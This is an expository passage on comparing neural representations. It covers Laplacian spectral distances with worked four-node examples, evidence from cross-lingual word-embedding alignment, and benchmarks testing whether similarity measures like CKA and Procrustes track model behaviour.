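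Every score also needs a shuffled baseline. To get one, the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including any anchor fit and refinement, on perhaps a hundred random pairings of the items. Repeating the refinement matters because ZoomOut tends to produce orthogonal maps and may raise the LFM similarity even for random pairs. Sarkar's version makes the map exactly orthogonal, so the LFM similarity is always 1. When the matches are known and the constant pattern is left out, the expected baseline for the overlap is $k/n$, or 5% for 50 patterns and 1,000 items.

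It also helps to have an upper reference point, which we can get by rebuilding one model's graph with half or double the neighbours and comparing the new basis with the old one. This shows how much the graph settings alone can reduce the overlap. If the overlap between these two bases is 0.8, then 0.75 between two different models is close to the best one could expect.

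## Comparing spectra without matched items

The scores in the last section all require a map between the two models, but comparing Laplacian eigenvalues does not. An isometry leaves them unchanged, so two isometric latent spaces have the same list of eigenvalues. A researcher can compare the lists even if no item appears in both samples, but very different arrangements of the data can produce similar lists.

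### Three distances

Sarkar applied the normalised spectral distance $d_k$ to image and text encoders with $k=50$. This distance divides each graph's $k$ smallest nonzero eigenvalues by the largest of them, then takes the root-mean-square difference between the two lists. A small $k$ limits the comparison to the broadest patterns, and a larger $k$ adds finer detail. Dividing by the largest of the $k$ eigenvalues removes any difference in overall scale, but an error in that eigenvalue then affects every term.

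Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, proposed a score for word embeddings. They had taken ten random samples of English nouns and compared each sample's neighbour graph with that of the Spanish translations. The two graphs had the same shape in only one case, so they wanted a measure of partial similarity. With the eigenvalues now sorted from largest to smallest, it is

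$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda^A_i-\lambda^B_i)^2.$$

For each graph, we count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of the total, and $k$ is the smaller of the two counts. $\Delta$ is usually called "eigenvector similarity", but the name is misleading because $\Delta$ uses only eigenvalues and grows as the graphs become less alike.

$\Delta$ gives most weight to the roughest patterns, whereas a functional map uses the smoothest. It uses the unnormalized Laplacian of an unweighted graph, whose largest eigenvalue is at least one more than the highest number of edges at any node. Nodes with many edges can therefore strongly affect the score.

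The Intrinsic Multi-scale Distance (IMD) of Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, compares how heat fades on the two graphs. A node's heat kernel signature is the heat that remains there after a time $t$, and its sum over all nodes is the heat trace,

$$h(t)=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

and the distance is

$$\mathrm{IMD}=\max_{t>0}\;e^{-2(t+1/t)}\,\big|h_A(t)-h_B(t)\big|.$$

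The time $t$ sets the scale of the structure that the trace measures. At short times the trace depends on each node's immediate surroundings, and at very long times it approaches the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. The factor in front is largest at $t=1$ and almost zero outside the range from 0.1 to 10. IMD uses the normalised Laplacian and five neighbours per point. It estimates the trace from random vectors without computing individual eigenvalues, so it can handle large samples. The trace is a sum over nodes, so both graphs should have the same number of nodes.

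Despite its name, IMD depends very little on the smoothest patterns. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian average 1 if every node has an edge, so at $t=1$ the heat trace of a 10,000-point graph is at least $10{,}000/e$, or about 3,680. The 50 smoothest patterns contribute at most 50 to that total. They matter much more at $t=10$, but IMD's weighting factor is about ten million times smaller there than at its peak. Plotting the two heat traces over a wide range of times gives more information than the single IMD value.

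### A path, a star and a square

Three four-node graphs show how the distances work. The path joins the nodes in a line (a–b–c–d), the star joins one central node to the other three, and the square joins the nodes in a ring.

| Graph | Normalised Laplacian | Plain Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 |
| Star | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 4 |
| Square | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 4 |

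For the normalised distance between the path and the star, drop the zeros and divide each list by 2. This gives 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 0.5, 0.5, 1, so

$$d_3=\sqrt{\tfrac13(0.25^2+0.25^2+0^2)}=0.204.$$

With $k=2$, the lists become $(0.333, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the distance rises to 0.471. Distances computed with different values of $k$ are therefore not comparable.

For $\Delta$, both plain spectra add up to 6, and 90% of that is 5.4. The path reaches it with two eigenvalues ($3.414+2=5.414$) and the star needs three, so $k=2$ and

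$$\Delta=(3.414-4)^2+(2-1)^2=1.343.$$

For IMD, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$h_{\text{path}}(t)-h_{\text{star}}(t)=e^{-0.5t}+e^{-1.5t}-2e^{-t}.$$

This difference is largest, at 0.148, when $t$ is about 2.2. The weighting moves the maximum to about $t=1.2$, where the weighted difference is 0.0019.

| Pair | $d_3$ | $\Delta$ | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and star | 0.204 | 1.343 | 0.0019 |
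| Path and square | 0.204 | 0.343 | 0.0019 |
| Star and square | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the three distances are zero for the star and the square, while the third is larger for them than for any other pair. Anyone who reports a spectral distance should therefore specify which Laplacian and which part of the spectrum it uses.

### What eigenvalues cannot tell

Identical graphs always have equal spectra, but different graphs can too. The star has a central node and the square doesn't, yet their normalised spectra are the same. Switching to the plain Laplacian separates this pair, but some larger graphs share a plain spectrum too. Gordon, Webb and Wolpert showed in 1992 that continuous shapes can also share a spectrum, so two drums with different outlines can have the same tones.

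Exact coincidences are probably rare among large graphs with weighted edges. A more serious limitation is that eigenvalues contain no information about which item is at which node. Renumbering the items replaces the Laplacian $L$ with $PLP^\top$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

Two models can have identical eigenvalues even if no two items are neighbours in both. For example, suppose one model arranges four items in the path a–b–c–d and another arranges them in the path b–d–a–c. The two graphs have no pair of neighbours in common, but all three distances are 0 because both graphs are four-item paths.

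This also rules out the shuffled baseline that works for scores based on a map.

### How much comes from the graph settings

Two graphs built in the same way already have somewhat similar spectra. With the normalised Laplacian, both lists of eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 and have the same average. For the normalised distance, both lists also rise steadily to exactly 1, so they have limited room to differ.

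By Weyl's law, the $i$-th eigenvalue on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface grows approximately as $i^{2/m}$ when $i$ is large, whatever the surface's shape. If the law held for all 50 eigenvalues, the spectra of any 10-dimensional surface and any 13-dimensional one would be about 0.04 apart, close to the 0.043 that Sarkar found between an image encoder and a text encoder. Fifty eigenvalues are probably too few for the law to be accurate in so many dimensions, but the calculation suggests that a small distance may mean little more than that the two datasets have similar dimensions.

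A control with random data would show how much of the similarity comes from the method:

1. For each model, draw as many random vectors as there are real ones, from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors.
2. Build both neighbour graphs with the same settings as before and compute the distance between their spectra.
3. Repeat this perhaps a hundred times and compare the results with the distance for the real data.

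If the random datasets are as close to each other as the real ones, the graph settings and the covariances are enough to explain the similarity. A second control could use real but unrelated data, such as photographs in one model and legal documents in the other. Comparing two separate samples from the same model would also show how much the spectrum varies by chance.

Tsitsulin and colleagues use a different reference. They make heat traces easier to interpret by dividing each one by the trace expected for a random graph in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. But such a graph has no geometry, so it can't show what a nearest-neighbour rule produces from structureless data.

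### Translating words between separate embeddings

The best-developed test of whether similar spectra make two spaces easier to align comes from word translation. Researchers train word vectors separately on text in two languages, align the spaces, and look up each test word's nearest neighbour in the other language. Accuracy is the share of test words whose nearest neighbour is a correct translation. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that IMD gave small distances between the word vectors of related languages, such as the Slavic ones, but this doesn't show that those languages' spaces are easier to align.

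Søgaard and colleagues compared $\Delta$ with accuracy on eight language pairs. They used fastText vectors and an alignment method by Conneau and colleagues that needs no dictionary. The method trains a map until a classifier can't distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors in the other language, then refines the map with Procrustes alignment. Søgaard and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses words spelled the same in both languages as anchors.

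| Languages | $\Delta$ | Accuracy, no anchors | Accuracy, identical words as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0% | 31.5% |
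| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1% | 28.0% |

The correlation between $\Delta$ and accuracy without anchors is −0.89, which the paper describes as near-perfect. On the same figures, the correlation is only −0.69 when identical words serve as anchors. $\Delta$ was best at identifying the three language pairs for which the anchor-free method failed completely, and using these crude anchors prevented this failure in all three. Unstable training also caused part of the failure, since those languages did as well as Turkish in about one run in ten.

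Søgaard and colleagues computed $\Delta$ between graphs of ten words and graphs of those words' dictionary translations. The formula doesn't use the word matches, but choosing the words required knowing the translations, an advantage that a real anchor-free comparison wouldn't have. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019) instead computes the score on the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, which needs no dictionary.

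Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, tested this version on 556 language pairs from three collections of dictionaries, with several alignment methods. They compared it with a score of their own, the singular value gap:

$$\mathrm{SVG}=\sum_i(\log\sigma^A_i-\log\sigma^B_i)^2.$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the word vectors spread along each principal direction, so this score needs neither a neighbour graph nor matched words. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation with translation accuracy. In each case, greater distance correlated with lower accuracy.

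| Measure | PanLex (420 pairs) | MUSE (108 pairs) | Google Translate (28 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | 0.49–0.53 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Singular value gap | 0.74–0.76 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Geographic distance | 0.62–0.66 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.22–0.35 |

At best, $\Delta$ explains a little over a quarter of the variation in accuracy. On the two larger collections, the geographic distance between languages predicted accuracy better than $\Delta$ did. Adding $\Delta$ to the singular value gap and the linguistic and geographic distances did not significantly improve predictions of translation accuracy.

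The singular value gap did much better, perhaps because building a neighbour graph discards useful information. Its lead may be slightly inflated because the team chose 40 singular values after seeing that this number worked best, but the gap also beat $\Delta$ when computed from all the singular values. PanLex counts every language pair in both directions and reuses each language in many pairs, so the results aren't independent and provide less evidence for all the measures than the same number of independent pairs would.

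$\Delta$ predicted performance less consistently on other tasks. The correlation was 0.67 for transferring a grammar parser between languages but only 0.13 for machine translation into English.

### Corpus size, training and domain

A correlation between spectra and accuracy could arise because both depend on how well the word vectors were trained. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) found strong evidence for this in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*. Accuracy in translating from English into another language correlated at 0.72 with the size of that language's Wikipedia. When they trained Spanish vectors on progressively larger samples of text, translation improved, and so did the similarity scores, including $\Delta$.

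They also compared Spanish with languages spoken in the same regions. With its full Wikipedia, Spanish had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.572, compared with 0.066 for Quechua. When they cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, about 409,000 words, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. The shortage of text alone made Spanish as hard to align as Quechua.

The gap between Spanish and Basque narrowed from 0.291 to 0.129 after the texts were matched in amount and topic and every word was then reduced to its dictionary form. But the last step narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the Spanish score, from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score barely changed. This result is therefore weaker evidence that differences in grammar were the obstacle.

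Aligning English with English is the cleanest control, because two well-trained sets of vectors for the same language should match every word to itself. But when one set was trained on a smaller corpus, that corpus needed a million sentences for a perfect score on frequent words and five million for rarer ones. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Corpus size is only part of the explanation. Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, and the anchor-free method still translated nothing correctly. The text's subject and the training algorithm also affect accuracy. English and Spanish vectors aligned well when both came from parliamentary proceedings, or both from medical documents, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed. Switching only the Spanish side to another fastText algorithm cut accuracy from 81.9% to zero. The paper gives no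 $\Delta$ for these mismatched pairs, so it's unclear whether the score would have predicted the low accuracy.

Even processing the finished vectors can change the score. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that $\Delta$ dropped significantly when the vectors had fewer dimensions. Lower values should mean easier alignment, but Søgaard and colleagues got mixed results when they trained 40-dimensional vectors instead of 300-dimensional ones. Accuracy rose for Estonian, Finnish and Greek but fell for Spanish (from 82% to 50%), Hungarian, Polish and Turkish.

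### Making the spectra match

If similar spectra make alignment easier, training word vectors to have similar spectra should improve translation. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) tested this in *IsoVec*. They trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors with an added penalty for differences between each language's eigenvalues and those of a fixed set of English vectors. The table compares results with and without the penalty, averaged over five runs.

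| Language | $\Delta$, ordinary | $\Delta$, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 62.7 | 38.7 | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| Ukrainian | 49.9 | 38.3 | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Tamil | 74.7 | 39.5 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The spectra became much more similar, but accuracy improved only slightly. The Tamil gain is well within the variation between runs. (These values of $\Delta$ are far larger than those of Søgaard and colleagues because the graphs contain 10,000 words instead of ten.)

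Other changes to training raised accuracy while making the spectra less alike. When the team initialised the Ukrainian vectors with those of their known English translations and penalised the distance between the two after a Procrustes alignment, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 17.1% and $\Delta$ rose from 49.9 to 77.2.

Across all the runs that used known translations, $\Delta$ and accuracy had a correlation of +0.57, when it should have been negative. This correlation comes mostly from differences between languages, since the Tamil vectors had low $\Delta$ and also translated poorly. Within each language, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.17. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that such measures may detect large differences between pairs of spaces but not small ones. That would explain why $\Delta$ worked better in the earlier studies, which covered a wider range of languages.

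### Contextual and multilingual models

All of this evidence concerns static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Modern language models produce vectors that depend on context, and one model often covers many languages. Researchers studying these models usually have matched text, so they have less need to rely on eigenvalues alone.

*Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (2021) aligned vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model, and translated words about 10% more accurately than with fastText vectors. It measured how similar the two languages' spaces were by comparing the cosines between words in one language with those between their translations, using 1,500 known pairs. The context vectors came from parallel text, which may explain much of the improvement.

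In *A Massively Multilingual Analysis of Cross-linguality in Shared Embedding Space*, Jones, Wang and Mahowald (2021) studied 5,050 language pairs in two multilingual sentence encoders, LaBSE and LASER. They measured how similar the languages' vectors were and how well each encoder matched translated sentences. The amount of training data from a language's whole family predicted these results better than the amount from the language itself. Corpus size therefore remains a confounder in multilingual models, but a language can also benefit from text in related languages.

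More recent work still uses matched inputs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes comparing languages by computing CKA on parallel text. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. This can hide structure that two languages share. It could also distort a neighbour graph built from angles, so it makes sense to subtract the mean vector first.

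No study as large as Dubossarsky and colleagues' appears to have tested whether Laplacian eigenvalues predict how well separately trained language models align.

### When to run a spectrum-only check

Comparing eigenvalues is most useful when someone has stored vectors from two models but no matched items, and plans to try an anchor-free alignment. Such methods can take a long time and fail without warning. In the first word-translation test, the pairs with the largest $\Delta$ were the ones that failed. The comparison can also help decide which of many pairs to examine first.

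Both samples should be the same size and cover similar material, and both graphs should use the same settings. The distance should then be compared with both the variation between samples from one model and the distances between random datasets. No single threshold works for every pair of models.

If the distance is much larger than the variation between samples, the cause may be an undertrained model, mismatched data or a disconnected graph, and these are worth checking for before attempting alignment. Alignment can still partly succeed when the distance is large. English and Finnish had the largest $\Delta$ of the eight pairs and still reached 28% accuracy with identical words as anchors. If the distance is small, the next step is to find some matched items, because only they can show whether the two models represent particular items in similar ways. When matched items are already available,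 the overlap between the two smooth subspaces is a better measure, and it can use the same two graphs.

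## Testing whether similarity scores track model behaviour

A high similarity score does not by itself show that two models behave alike, although researchers often treat it as evidence that they do. The link has to be tested separately, and two benchmarks do this for CKA, Procrustes distance and other measures. Neither includes a functional-map score, and no one appears to have published a test of whether such scores track behaviour. The benchmarks are still useful here because they include some closely related measures.

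### Stitching, accuracy and outputs

Two models can behave alike in at least three ways. One model's classifier may work on the other's representations, as in the stitching experiments of Fumero and colleagues. The models may also have similar accuracy, or they may give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar outputs. Suppose two image classifiers each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 photographs, but if their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 20. High agreement does imply similar accuracy, since classifiers that disagree on five of the photographs can't differ in accuracy by more than five percentage points.

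Even identical representations don't guarantee similar outputs, because a change confined to later layers can alter the outputs without changing the earlier representations. For example, if we copy a network and swap the copy's final-layer weights for "cat" and "dog", the hidden layers stay the same and every similarity score between them is perfect, but the copy labels cats as dogs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes this point more generally for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers.

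Stitching can mislead when the part of the second model after the stitch is a single linear layer $W$. A trainable linear stitch $S$ turns the first model's representation $z$ into the output $WSz$. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, $WS$ can be any matrix of its shape, so training the stitch amounts to training a new linear classifier on $z$. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that the stitching error then depends only on the first model's representations. A low stitching error shows that those representations suit the task, but not that they resemble the second model's. Fumero and colleagues avoided this problem by stitching with a rotation that they did not train on the task.

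### Ranking distances against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, introduced the earlier of the two benchmarks. Each test needs a collection of representations and a numerical measure $f$ of behaviour, such as probe accuracy.

1. Take the representation $A$ with the highest $f$ as the reference.
2. For every other representation $B$, compute the behavioural gap $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$.
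3. Report the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

The table gives Spearman's $\rho$, the ordinary correlation between ranks, for tests on the language model BERT. Weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the original vectors.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
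| Training seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Inference with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Number stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first test is fairly easy because probe accuracy and the distances both depend strongly on a layer's depth. The last three tests are closer to comparing two finished models, and their correlations are much lower. Ding and colleagues note that accuracy varied less between models on the stress tests than on the word-overlap test, which may explain part of the drop.

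The deletion test measures how insensitive CKA is to lost components. The team removed principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded a threshold, the typical distance between two training seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after 97% of the components were gone. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed the threshold at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

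CKA can be much less sensitive than Procrustes distance to the loss of a direction with a small singular value. Suppose a representation has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, and someone deletes the smaller one. CKA depends on the squares of these values, so it falls only from 1 to 0.99995. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both representations to unit norm, rises from 0 to 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is still small but about 200 times the change in CKA.

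Weighted CCA was the most sensitive to deletion but was too sensitive to the training seed. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of one BERT model and layer 7 of another trained with a different seed than between layer 7 and any other layer of the first model.

### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) test 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven image, text and graph datasets. Two of their six tests concern behaviour. For each architecture and dataset, they train ten models that differ only in their random seeds and compare the final hidden layers of all 45 pairs. In one test, they correlate the similarity scores with the accuracy gap between the two models in each pair, and in the other, with the difference between their outputs.

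They measure output difference in two ways. One is the share of items on which the predicted labels disagree. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$, averaged over items:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/m_c)$ is a standard measure of how far $p$ is from $m$. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities, so it also detects changes in confidence that don't change the predicted labels.

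Three of the other tests check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained in different ways, for example on true labels and on random ones. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores. A measure can pass these tests and still fail the behavioural ones. IMD, the spectral distance based on how heat fades on two neighbour graphs, got a perfect score of 1.00 for separating image networks by how random their training labels were. For the same architecture, its correlation was 0.17 with accuracy gaps and −0.11 with output differences.

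No measure did well in every domain. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure to suit the task.

Two other measures in the benchmark are relevant to functional maps. Jaccard similarity, the best measure overall for images, compares each item's list of nearest neighbours in the two models. IMD also starts from nearest neighbours but discards the information about which item is where. This suggests that the neighbour graph and the identity of the items both matter, and a functional map keeps both.

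The results for the eigenspace overlap score are less encouraging. The score resembles the overlap between two smooth subspaces, except that it uses all the directions of the raw representations and weights them equally. For BERT, it correlated at −0.38 with accuracy gaps and −0.21 with output differences, though the correlation with output differences reached 0.49 for one image network. Keeping only smooth patterns might help, but this would need testing.

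### Turning CKA into a random walk

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extend CKA with ideas from diffusion geometry, which studies data by following random walks between points. Let $S$ be a model's table of similarities between $N$ examples. Centring its rows and columns gives $K=HSH$, where $H=I-\frac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two models' centred tables,

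$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|_F\,\|K_B\|_F}.$$

The table $K$ has negative entries, so it can't describe a random walk. Khandait and Gerken shift and rescale it:

$$P=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha K,$$

where $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every entry of $P$ nonnegative. Each row of $K$ sums to 0, so each row of $P$ sums to 1 and holds the step probabilities of a walk. Centring $P$ removes the added constant, and the cosine ignores $\alpha$. Computing CKA from $P$ therefore gives exactly the original score.

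For three points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with products as similarities, $\alpha$ is $1/3$ and

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A walker at one end never jumps directly to the other, but reaches it in two steps with probability $1/9$. With many points, this walk is much less local than one on a neighbour graph. No entry of $P$ exceeds $2/N$, so every step is fairly close to a uniform jump.

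The first extension replaces $P$ with its power $P^t$, which describes $t$ steps of the walk. Since $K\mathbf 1=0$, the cross terms vanish:

$$P^t=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha^tK^t.$$

In linear CKA, the eigenvalues of $K$ are proportional to the variances of the principal components, so taking powers of $K$ gives even more weight to the largest components. This extension is therefore unlikely to fix CKA's insensitivity to small components. The reported multi-scale score also gives only one third of its weight to the two-step measure and two thirds to the ordinary one.

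The other extension, alternating diffusion (AD), multiplies the matrices of several layers of a network, $P_n\cdots P_2P_1$, and compares the products for two networks. A walker takes one step according to each layer, so two examples are strongly linked only if a chain of similar examples connects them through the layers. AD-CKA starts from CKA's similarities, while AD-DistCorr starts from the distances between examples, as in distance correlation, a measure closely related to CKA.

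Alternating diffusion comes from work on combining data from several sensors that observe the same thing, and its theory assumes that each sensor adds independent noise. The layers of a network don't satisfy this assumption, because each layer is a function of the one before. Khandait and Gerken call the assumption an idealisation.

Long products also approach a uniform matrix, so they use at most eight layers and high-precision arithmetic. Part of this problem seems avoidable. The cross terms vanish here too, which leaves

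$$H\,P_n\cdots P_1\,H=\alpha_n\cdots\alpha_1\,K_n\cdots K_1.$$

One could therefore multiply the centred tables directly and rescale after each step, but a single direction would still tend to dominate a long product.

### Results on language models

Khandait and Gerken ran the ReSi tests on their measures. The table shows correlations for three language models on two tasks: SST-2, classifying the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, and MNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Outputs" refers to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A positive number means that model pairs with less similar representations also differed more in behaviour.

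| Test | CKA | Procrustes | IMD | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SST-2 accuracy, ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| SST-2 accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SST-2 outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SST-2 outputs, ALBERT | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
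| MNLI accuracy, BERT | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| MNLI accuracy, ALBERT | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| MNLI accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MNLI outputs, BERT | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.39 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| MNLI outputs, ALBERT | 0.28 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| MNLI outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.34 |

The paper's main results come from the BERT and SmolLM2 rows for SST-2. On that dataset, AD-CKA raises the correlation with BERT's accuracy gaps from −0.06 to 0.43, and AD-DistCorr reaches a correlation of 0.74 for SmolLM2's outputs. On MNLI, AD-DistCorr with the same layers has a correlation of −0.34 for SmolLM2's outputs, so pairs with higher similarity scores tended to differ more.

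Averaging all twelve rows reverses the ranking. CKA averages 0.31, Procrustes 0.24, AD-CKA 0.16, AD-DistCorr 0.15 and IMD −0.02. Ordinary distance correlation, which isn't in the table, averages 0.33. On this evidence, a researcher choosing one measure for language models would do better with an ordinary one.

The choice of layers makes the high scores harder to interpret. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken combined five layers spread through the network to predict accuracy gaps but only the last two to predict output differences. They used other combinations for other architectures, and apparently chose them using the same models whose results they report. There was no choice of layers for the ordinary measures, because ReSi always uses the final hidden layer.

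### Images and unfamiliar data

The image results are weak for every measure. On accuracy gaps for a 100-class version of ImageNet, multi-scale CKA scored 0.38 for one ResNet, barely above CKA's 0.36. AD-DistCorr scored 0.32 for one VGG network but −0.28 and −0.19 for two vision transformers. Averaged over all seven architectures, AD-DistCorr scored 0.03, CKA 0.01 and IMD −0.06.

Khandait and Gerken also used the stress tests of Ding and colleagues, which measure accuracy on data unlike the training data. On the antonym test, AD-CKA probably scores $\rho=0.41$, against 0.24 for Procrustes distance. Their table lists AD-CKA at 0.41 under $\tau$ (Kendall's rank correlation) and 0.29 under $\rho$, but these headings seem to be swapped. It also lists Procrustes at 0.24 under $\tau$ and 0.18 under $\rho$, while the original benchmark has $\rho=0.243$ and $\tau=0.178$. On the number test, the corresponding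 values are 0.20 for AD-CKA and 0.12 for CKA, the best of the older measures.

This is better evidence for combining layers than the ReSi results, because the team used all eight layers and so didn't have to choose which to include. But the older figures are averages over eight separate layers, including any uninformative ones. Comparing AD-CKA with the average of the eight layers' distances would show whether the matrix product itself helps.

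### What 45 pairs can show

Ten models give 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent. One unusual model can produce a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose nine models have similar accuracy, and the tenth is much less accurate and has a very different representation. Its nine pairs then have the largest accuracy gaps and the largest distances. Even if the order of the other 36 pairs is random, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.48, which is higher than AD-CKA's 0.43 for BERT.

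If the 45 pairs were independent, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. The real threshold is higher and depends on the models. Ding and colleagues left confidence intervals out of their first two tests because the models' randomness was correlated, which would invalidate p-values that assume independence. With 24 existing measures and many combinations of model and dataset, some high correlations will also occur by chance.

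Accuracy gaps are also noisy. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, so if two models disagree on 5% of them, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about 0.8 percentage points. That may be as large as the real differences between training seeds, and no similarity measure could predict gaps that are mostly noise. Differences in outputs are a better target because they count every item on which the models differ, including those that cancel out in the accuracy gap.

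The benchmarks also use small models. SmolLM2, the largest, has 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current language models.

### When alignment limits the stitching error

Theory gives firmer results for stitching than the benchmarks do for accuracy or outputs. Insulla and colleagues consider feeding model A's representation $z_A$ through a linear stitch into the rest of model B. They assume squared-error loss, and they assume that moving B's representation by a distance $d$ changes B's output by at most $\kappa d$. Let $E$ be the error that remains after the best linear prediction of $z_B$ from $z_A$:

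$$E=\min_S\,\mathbb E\,\|Sz_A-z_B\|^2.$$

If $R_B$ is the error of model B, their bound on the error $R_{\mathrm{stitch}}$ of the stitched model is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{R_{\mathrm{stitch}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_B}+\kappa\sqrt E.$$

The stitch's output differs from B's usual representation by a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt E$. The rest of B magnifies this difference by at most $\kappa$, and the result adds to the error B already had.

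The connection to functional maps comes from a second formula for $E$. Treat each principal component as a function on the data and scale it to unit length. If $c_{ij}$ is the inner product between A's $i$-th component and B's $j$-th, and $\eta_j$ is the variance of B's $j$-th component, then

$$E=\sum_j\eta_j\Big(1-\sum_ic_{ij}^2\Big).$$

The table of $c_{ij}$ is built like a functional map, but with principal components instead of the smoothest patterns on a graph, so the bound doesn't apply to a Laplacian functional map without further assumptions. The bound doesn't use ordinary CKA either, because CKA weights the components by the variances of both models. If B's output depends strongly on a component with little variance, $\kappa\sqrt E$ can be large even when CKA is close to 1.

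Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if exact maps exist in both directions between A's representation and B's, the two representations support the same classifiers for every task that depends only on the input. Suppose a map $m$ turns A's representation into B's without error, so that $z_B=m(z_A)$. Any classifier $h$ on B then gives a classifier on A with the same outputs, $h(m(z_A))$. The same argument applies from B to A. The proof needs deterministic encoders and a family of allowed maps that is closed under composition, meaning that applying one allowed map after another always gives an allowed map.

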